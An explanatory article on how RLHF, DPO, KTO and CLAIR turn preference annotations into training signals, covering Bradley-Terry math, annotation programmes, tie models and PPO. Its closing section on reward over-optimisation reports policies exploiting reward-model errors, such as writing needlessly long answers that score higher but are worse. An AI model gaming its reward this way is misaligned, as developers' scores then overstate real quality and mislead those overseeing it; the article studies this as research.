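# How RLHF, DPO, KTO and CLAIR turn preference annotations into goals for language models

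## What a preference annotation is and how the four methods use it

A preference annotation is a recorded judgement of one or more of a language model's responses to a prompt. It can be a choice between two responses, a rating, a thumbs-up or an edit. Annotators can be paid workers, experts, users or other language models. Developers collect thousands of annotations and train the model on them so that it gives more responses of the kind annotators favoured. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) are three ways to do this training, while contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR) creates the data for it.

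Preference training happens after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the training that follows into three kinds. Developers train the model on example answers to questions, on preferences, and on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference training mostly covers style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

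### Why developers train on judgements

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever the system does. In a video game, the score can be the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how anyone would write that rule, since it would have to work from the robot's sensor readings. A rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what the designer wanted. Demonstrations avoid this problem, but only for tasks a person can perform. Christiano and colleagues needed only people who could recognise the right behaviour. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and used about an hour of this feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

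Much of what people want from a language model is, like the backflip, easier to judge than to demonstrate. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. There is no correct answer to check against, but a reader who could write neither poem can still choose between them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) likewise observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. They add that imitating human text is not enough, because a developer may want a model to know about a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it in half of its answers.

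An easier task doesn't guarantee that annotators agree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, reports that annotators agreed about 73% of the time. The paper calls this quite high for such a complex task, and it probably is, but it means that two trained annotators would disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons.

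### From the developer's instructions to the model's behaviour

The developer expresses a goal in written instructions, which annotators apply to particular responses. The training algorithm uses the recorded judgements but not the instructions.

The instructions can be very short. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors one or two sentences describing each task, and the contractors then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, wrote detailed guidance for each task, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Annotators had to infer what the writer of each prompt intended and also consider whether the content was untruthful or harmful. These aims can conflict, for example when a user requests something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness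 for the training data, but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who followed the instructions could therefore have judged the same pair differently at the two stages.

Information can be lost at each step. The InstructGPT annotators had not written most of the prompts, so they could misread what a user wanted. A recorded choice also leaves out the reason for it. Two responses may differ in length, tone and a matter of fact, and D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, which introduced CLAIR, that irrelevant differences make it hard for training to pick out the one that mattered. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than to human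 values more broadly. Lambert notes that commercial developers keep their data closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a finished model reflects the instructions its annotators received.

### Models as probability distributions

A judgement can change a language model by changing its probability distribution over responses. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. Real responses can be hundreds of tokens long, which makes their probabilities tiny, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of the three-token response is ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.1, or about −4.6. A log-probability closer to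 zero means a more likely response.

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses by raising their log-probability. After SFT, developers keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and continue training another copy, called the policy. Comparing the two shows what preference training has changed. If the policy gives a response twice the probability that the reference model does, the log of the ratio is ln 2, about 0.69. If the response has become less likely, the log ratio is negative.

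The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the policy differs from the reference model across all responses to a prompt. It is the average log ratio over responses drawn from the policy. If a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5 each while the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability.

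Developers limit how far training moves the policy from the reference model, for two reasons that Rafailov and colleagues give. A learned measure of quality is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted to, and without a limit the policy may drift away from them. The policy may also collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer. A setting called beta controls the strength of the limit.

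The last tool needed is the logistic function, written σ, which turns any number into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function maps z = 0 to 0.5, z = 2 to about 0.88 and z = −2 to about 0.12. Its inverse maps a probability p to ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

### The Bradley-Terry model and a vote of seven to three

One small case will recur in later sections. A user asks how to improve their sleep, a question that Lambert uses to show how much responses can differ in format. Response A is a single plain sentence of advice. Response B is a long plan with headings and lists. Ten annotators see both, and seven prefer A. The vote share of A, the fraction of annotators who prefer it, is 0.7. (The votes are invented.)

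The Bradley-Terry model connects such votes to scores. It gives each response to a prompt a number r, its reward, and takes the chance that an annotator prefers A to B to be

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) shows that the two forms are equal. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

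Developers normally use the formula in reverse, since they have the votes and want the rewards. With a vote share of 0.7 the reward difference must satisfy σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7, and so

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the difference that makes the ten recorded votes most probable. An even split would have given a difference of zero, and a nine-to-one split about 2.2. The votes determine only the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 0.85 and 0 fit them exactly as well as 10.85 and 10. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted their rewards so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

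The formula can fit any set of votes on a single pair, but applying it to many pairs assumes that all the annotators' choices reflect one scale of quality.

### How the methods came about

The statisticians Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952 for comparisons of any kind. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used it to fit rewards for Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. Over the next few years, researchers applied the approach to text, especially summaries (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, 2024). In 2022 InstructGPT extended it to general instructions. Annotators preferred the outputs of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

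Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 because they found RLHF complicated and often unstable. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) questioned the need for comparisons, arguing that approvals and disapprovals of single responses are cheaper and more plentiful. CLAIR, also from 2024, was motivated by the concern that the two responses in a comparison tend to differ in too many ways at once.

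### What goes in, what is fitted and what comes out

RLHF starts with a set of prompts, a set of comparisons and a model that has been through SFT. It first uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single score. In the sleep example, the reward model should learn to score A about 0.85 above B. RLHF then trains the policy, the model that writes responses, to get higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The trained policy is the output, and the reward model is a by-product. Because the reward model can score responses that no annotator has read, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage could use 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

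DPO takes a reference model and a set of preference pairs, each a prompt with one response marked preferred and one rejected. It trains only the policy. Instead of a reward model's score, it uses an implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference model's. Training widens the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the penalty for moving away from the reference model is still built into the training objective through that model. The ten votes on the sleep question become ten preference pairs, seven with A preferred and three with B.

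KTO takes single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable. Here too, training fits only the policy, but it compares each response's implicit reward with a reference point, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model in general. Training pushes the implicit reward of desirable responses above that point and that of undesirable ones below it. The idea comes from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to some starting level. A developer who has only comparisons can split each pair, labelling the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable. The ten votes would yield twenty labels, with A desirable in seven cases and undesirable in three, and B the reverse. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this in their experiments and admit that it is naive, since the better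 of two responses may still be poor.

CLAIR creates preference pairs from prompts, the model that the developer wants to train, and a reviser, which is a model or person that improves a response while changing as little as possible. In each pair, the model's own response is the rejected one and the revision is the preferred one. CLAIR does not train a model, so the developer must still combine these pairs with a training objective. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried DPO, a version of KTO adapted to pairs, SFT on the revisions alone, and two objectives of their own. CLAIR would not use the ten votes on the sleep question. If the model being trained had written response A, the annotators' favourite, A would become the rejected response in a new pair, and a lightly improved version of A would become the preferred one.

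The annotator in CLAIR is normally a language model, though a person could also revise the responses. Meta used human revisions in developing its Llama 3.1 models, but apparently to raise quality rather than to keep the changes small. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo to revise the responses of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much weaker model, to 32,000 prompts. The developer's goal shaped the pairs of original and revised responses through the revision prompt, in which the researchers asked for more clarity, correctness and engagement, and through whatever preferences GPT-4-turbo had already acquired in training.

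## Collecting the annotations

A team that wants preference annotations has to find prompts, generate responses, decide what annotators will record, hire and instruct the annotators, and check their work. This is expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Such a contract might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and he expects teams to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones. He also notes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods behind it. Outsiders therefore depend on the few programmes that researchers have described in detail.

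### Prompts and the models that answer them

Ouyang and colleagues began with prompts written by their contractors, because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks, and others were based on use cases that customers had described when applying for access. Once an early model could follow instructions, the team collected prompts from people trying it on OpenAI's website, who had seen a notice that their prompts might be used. The researchers removed near-duplicates, allowed at most 200 prompts per user and filtered out personal information. Customers wrote about 80% of the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training set. Over 96% of the data was in English.

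The next choice is which models should write the responses. Lambert reports that on-policy data is commonly assumed to work best. This means responses sampled from the model being trained or, more loosely, from its current family. Models write differently, so a judgement about one model's text may not apply to another's. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used responses from models that had been through SFT, and some used responses from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Data stops being on-policy as the model changes. Meta collected new annotations in each training cycle, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its paper on the family that includes Llama 3.1.

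Some preference pairs don't need an annotator. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can run the prompt with and without that rule, then mark the first poem as preferred and the second as rejected, with the full prompt attached to both.

### What each form of judgement records

According to Lambert, the largest decision in collecting preference data is whether to collect relative judgements or scores for single responses. Most teams train on relative judgements, and some keep scores as extra information.

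| Form | What it records | What it loses | Which methods can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which response is better | How much better, and whether either is good | RLHF and DPO directly; KTO after splitting the pair |
| Choice with strength | Which is better and by how much | Whether either is good | As for a pairwise choice, usually after dropping the strength |
| Ranking of several responses | Their order | The size of the gaps | RLHF and DPO as a set of pairs; KTO after splitting them |
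| Rating | A score for each response | Differences between responses with equal scores | KTO after a cut-off; RLHF and DPO after pairing |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Approval or disapproval of one response | Degree, and any comparison | KTO directly; RLHF and DPO only if a prompt has both an approved and a disapproved response |
| Human edit | A better response and the exact changes | Why the editor made each change | RLHF and DPO with the edit preferred to the original; KTO after splitting the pair |

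Another weakness of ratings is that annotators may use the scale differently, so one person's 3 can be another's 4. This matters less when the same person compares two responses. Some teams collect several ratings per response to record part of the reason for a judgement. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes two such datasets. In HelpSteer, people scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Comparisons can include similar detail. Annotators for MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, compared responses separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and the dataset also includes how long they took.

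Training often ignores the strength of a preference, but teams use it to filter pairs. Meta's annotators chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better", and Meta trained its reward model and ran DPO only on pairs in the top two categories. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some evidence that weak preferences are unreliable. In its small retest, ten people repeated comparisons after three days, and only 17 of 29 slight preferences stayed on the same side. Filtering out weak preferences leaves the model with no examples of close calls.

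Meta also let annotators improve the response they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it revise its answer. Some annotations therefore rank three responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. An edited response can be better than anything the model sampled, but its quality depends on the editor's skill. CLAIR's data also pairs each response with a revision ranked above it.

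### Rankings and the pairs they contain

Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank four to nine responses to each prompt to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

The pairs taken from one ranking are not independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A is above C without any further judgement. Four responses form six pairs, and six independent choices could turn out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but there are only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings. One mistake can also affect several pairs. An annotator who misreads the best of K responses and ranks it last gets K − 1 pairs wrong.

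When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each of a prompt's K responses appeared in up to K − 1 separate updates. After a single pass, the reward model had overfitted, meaning it had learned the training examples too closely to predict new ones well. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which also took less computation because the reward model had to score each response only once.

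### InstructGPT's annotators and instructions

Ouyang and colleagues recruited their contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers measured how often the candidates' answers matched their own. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7, and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The researchers couldn't legally select people by demographic group, so they used this last question as a partial substitute. They aimed for 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but made the final choice subjectively. Anyone who passed had therefore shown that they judged much as the researchers did.

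The instructions changed during the project. The published excerpt comes from the final evaluations and defines three aims. A helpful response uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't ramble. A truthful response is accurate and corrects false premises. A harmless response avoids, among other things, abuse and bad real-world advice. Truthfulness and harmlessness normally took priority over helpfulness, but annotators could favour a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, annotators were told to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

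On the first screen, annotators rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contained violent content or failed to follow the instruction. The researchers had earlier asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because annotators had to guess too much about how people would use the text. On the second screen, annotators ranked all the responses to the prompt, and the interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. The rankings supplied the comparisons for the reward model.

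The screened annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group hired from the same vendors without the screening test. This suggests that screening did little for agreement, although the groups may not have judged equally difficult comparisons. In earlier work on summaries, researchers also agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the task itself may limit agreement. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, with 22% each, followed by Americans with 17%.

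### A larger programme in 2025

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes an NVIDIA programme in which more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions produced 40,476 comparisons. The prompts came from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT, and two models from a pool of 17 responded to each prompt. The data is therefore not on-policy for a developer training another model. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science prompts, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in languages other than English. They could search the internet but not use language models.

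Three to five annotators rated each pair on a six-level scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could also mark both responses as invalid, and the team removed the pair if even one annotator did so. The team then kept the three scores closest to each other, discarded the pair if these differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average. If five annotators compared the two responses to the sleep question and gave −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2, the team would keep the first three scores and record −2, a clear preference for the first response. The record would not show that two annotators preferred the second.

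Such filtering makes the reported agreement hard to compare with InstructGPT's. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, a measure of agreement beyond chance that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The figure covers only the data left after the team removed outlying scores and contested pairs, so it is weak evidence of how often two annotators initially agreed.

The programme's instructions to annotators may also have affected the trained model. Annotators of code had to consider comments and style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their judgements then did badly on code tests in which only correctness counted, scoring 54.8% on one of them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions are the reason. Clearer instructions can also raise agreement between annotators. After researchers improved their guidance for *Multimodal RewardBench*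 (2025), a test set for models that handle images and text, unanimous agreement on whether responses were correct rose from 61% to 75%.

The choice of vendor may also affect how strong the recorded preferences are. Annotators from Scale AI, who judged the general, science and coding prompts, mostly gave scores near 2 or −2. Those from Translated, who judged the other languages, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether the vendor's training or easier prompts caused the difference. Either way, a developer who kept only strong preferences would lose more of the multilingual data.

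Some teams replace human annotators with language models, which are cheaper and more consistent. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, found that people agreed with each other almost 80% of the time and models more than 90%. But models can agree because they share a bias, and Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to favour responses like its own. Combining people and models may work better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), models that had human guidance and retrieved examples relevant to the task matched human-verified labels more often than people or models did alone.

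### Converting one form into another

Teams often have annotations in one form and a training method that needs another. To use a comparison for KTO, a team can label the preferred answer desirable and the other undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this step naive, and it adds a judgement that the annotator never made. Lambert observes that the responses to a prompt may all be right or all be wrong. If both answers to the sleep question are good, the conversion still labels one undesirable, and if both are bad, it still labels one desirable. RLHF and DPO avoid this problem because they use only the difference between the two answers.

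A developer can turn ratings into binary labels by picking a cut-off. If 4 and 5 count as desirable, a response rated 3 gets the same label as one rated 1 and the opposite label from one rated 4. This happens even if a strict annotator gave the 3, a lenient one gave the 4, and both thought equally well of what they read. Leaving out the middle ratings would avoid some of these errors but leave less data.

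For RLHF or DPO, a developer can instead pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, as Lambert describes for UltraFeedback. A pair rated 5 and 4 then counts as much as a pair rated 5 and 1. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are harder to turn into pairs, since most products show a user only one response at a time.

### Dropping ties or modelling them

The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to a tie between A and B, so researchers usually drop tied pairs. InstructGPT's annotators could declare ties, but these were left out of reward model training. Wang and colleagues also left out tied pairs, but their annotators could not declare a tie. A pair counted as tied when opposing preferences cancelled out to a score of zero. A tie can therefore mean either that each annotator was indifferent or that annotators disagreed.

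Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, argue that dropping ties wastes judgements that were expensive to collect. They adapt two older extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. The chance that A wins becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + ν exp(r(B)))

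Swapping A and B in the formula gives the chance that B wins, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With ν = 1 there are no ties, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Chen and colleagues set ν to 3, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. For the sleep question, where the reward difference was 0.85, A has a 43.75% chance of winning, B has a 12.5% chance, and the chance of a tie is 43.75%.

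Davidson's 1970 version makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning (the square root of their product). With the setting that Chen and colleagues use, the same reward difference gives A a 36.5% chance of winning and B a 15.7% chance, with a 47.8% chance of a tie. A still wins 70% of the judgements that aren't ties, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In both versions, training on a win pushes the implicit rewards of the two responses apart, and training on a tie pulls them together.

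Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. For translation, a model produced 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO's training data, with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as preferred, made the results worse. The two modified versions of DPO did about as well with the ties as ordinary DPO did without them, and stayed closer to the reference model. These ties came from automatic scores, but people may declare ties for other reasons, such as finding both responses equally bad.

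### A product's own users as annotators

Companies can also collect annotations from their models' users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users know what they meant by their prompts, which InstructGPT's annotators had to guess. But nobody pays users to read carefully, and they sometimes approve of responses that aren't good for them. A company also can't easily check their judgments by slipping in questions with known answers or by asking the same question twice.

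Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate how carefully each user chooses. The two responses come from two models, one stronger than the other. Let μ be the fraction of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model's response, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully. Then

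P(user chooses the stronger model's response) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.74, a careful user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, someone with η = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time, and a random clicker 50%. Over 50 comparisons, the careful user would pick the stronger model about 37 times and the random clicker about 25 times. The method uses only these choices, not the text of the responses.

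To estimate attentiveness, Cai and Li use expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users and works out how likely each level is for each user, given that user's choices. It then revises the guess to fit these likelihoods, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The choices alone are not enough to distinguish μ from η, because a perfectly attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a mostly random one with μ = 1 and η = 0.2 would both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that experts could estimate it from a few dozen comparisons.

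The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. The researchers kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their choices with DPO. On UltraFeedback prompts, with two types of user, the trained model beat the original 67% of the time, compared with 63% without the filter. Gains in the other main tests ranged from one to six points. When the same model wrote both responses, μ was 0.5 and filtering made no difference. The approach is therefore poorly suited to on-policy data, although two checkpoints of one model could supply the two responses.

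Real users may be harder to sort than simulated ones. A careless user might always click the longer answer, and if the stronger model writes longer answers, the method would rate that user as attentive. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and the filter would remove their choices. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when μ varies between them, but the company would then need to estimate μ separately for each group.

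## RLHF: fitting a reward model and training against it

InstructGPT remains a useful example of RLHF's two stages, fitting the reward model and training the policy against it, because OpenAI published its settings in detail.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced, so that it outputs a single number instead of predicting the next token. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. They used it to train policies of every size, because reward models with 175 billion parameters were unstable in training.

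The reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a score r(x, y). If an annotator preferred response y₁ to response y₂, the loss for that pair is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the annotator's choice. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs.

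Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the short answer to the sleep question, A, at 1.2 and the long plan, B, at 0.5. It then predicts that an annotator will prefer A with probability σ(0.7) ≈ 0.67. The loss is −ln 0.67 ≈ 0.40 for a vote for A and −ln 0.33 ≈ 1.10 for a vote for B. The gradient of each vote's loss with respect to the gap between the scores has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model gave that vote. With seven votes for A and three for B, the gradients that widen the gap add up to 7 × 0.33 ≈ 2.3, and those that narrow it add up to 3 × 0.67 ≈ 2.0. Training therefore widens the gap until it reaches 0.85, where the predicted probability is 0.7 and the two totals are equal.

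Few pairs of responses get ten votes, and most of InstructGPT's got one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with chatbot arenas, where people compare answers from competing models. One arena collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. In preference data, a response often appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate its reward separately. The reward model has to use the text instead, giving similar scores to responses with similar features. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way predicts preferences more accurately as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the true reward varies smoothly with those features. That condition may not always hold, since changing one digit in a medicine's dose barely alters the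 text but can make the advice dangerous.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so a score of 3 for an answer about sleep and 2 for a poem doesn't show that the answer is better. This does little harm in the second stage, where the policy chooses between responses to the same prompt.

After training on some of the annotators' choices, InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the same annotators' other choices. Even a perfect model of the group would have made mistakes, because annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Its accuracy would have been about 84% if there had been the same level of disagreement on every pair of responses, and 73% if annotators had been unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

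### Training the policy with PPO

In the second stage, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's responses across all prompts. This objective has an exact solution, which is the starting point for DPO, but computing it would require a sum over every possible response. RLHF approaches it through many small updates instead. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. One update works like this:

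1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. InstructGPT's batches contained 512 responses. Suppose that one of them is response A to the sleep question.
2. The reward model scores the finished response. A gets 1.2.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty. Suppose A has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −45 under the reference model. The log ratio is 5, which means that A has become about 148 times as likely. InstructGPT's beta was 0.02, so the penalty is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 and the net reward is 1.1. Averaged over many sampled responses, this penalty equals beta times the KL divergence.
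4. The program adjusts the policy. Another network, the value function, has predicted how much reward the policy would get, say 0.8. A did better than this by 0.3, so the update makes its tokens more likely. If A had done worse than predicted, the update would have made them less likely.

PPO also limits the size of each update, because the score is based on one sampled response and is only a rough guide to which tokens were good. With InstructGPT's setting of 0.2, making a token more than 20% more likely than it was when the policy generated the response does not improve the training objective any further.

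InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses in about 500 batches, with each prompt appearing about eight times. The developer has to run four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Lambert points out that RLHF, unlike SFT, scores the response as a whole and also shows the model what to avoid.

The KL penalty doesn't preserve everything the model could do before. After PPO, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues tried raising beta to 2, a hundred times its usual value, but this didn't fully restore performance and sharply lowered the reward. Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked better, and the final InstructGPT models were trained this way.

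### InstructGPT's results in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues tested the result by asking annotators to compare models' outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to get it to follow instructions.

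These figures combine the effects of SFT and preference training. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons with a model that had SFT but no preference training, which come closer to isolating what preference training added. Training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

On tasks such as summarisation, where answers should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did no better on tests of bias.

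The prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, since most came from people already using its earlier versions. However, the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3, and also when the judges were annotators who had produced no training data, although they came from the same vendors. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is good evidence that RLHF can move a model a long way towards its annotators' preferences.

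The reward model can also pick up preferences that nobody intended. For example, InstructGPT's answer to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit arose because they told annotators to reward humility about what is known. Annotators may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

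### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model will give wrong scores to some of the responses that nobody has judged. Training makes responses that the reward model overrates more common and those it underrates rarer, so the policy's average score tends to overstate how good its responses are. If this continues until the responses get worse, researchers call it over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In the mildest, the policy improves, but by less than its scores rise, because each score is the response's true worth plus random error. If worth and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, on average only half of any gain in score is a gain in worth.

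Training can go worse when it moves the policy beyond the responses that annotators judged. Suppose longer answers were always better among those responses, and the reward model learned to favour length. The policy might then write answers longer than any that annotators saw, and the score would keep rising after the extra length stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

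Measuring the effect with human judges would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with InstructGPT's reward model. They called this the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking its gold score. Some runs used PPO, and others used best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged but samples n responses from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

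In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that these curves fitted well:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

PPO: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The constant a describes the early gains and b describes how quickly they run out. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. At d = 4 the gain has disappeared. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

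Larger reward models and more data both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the PPO formula to methods that train the policy directly on preferences, such as DPO. It used GPT-4's judgements of which response was better instead of gold scores, and the formula again fitted well. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

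Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the results depended on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score achievable with a proxy grew roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, would increase it only about 1.4 times. Their theory also implies that the limit on KL divergence should grow in line with ln M, so a developer with little data should stop optimizing sooner.

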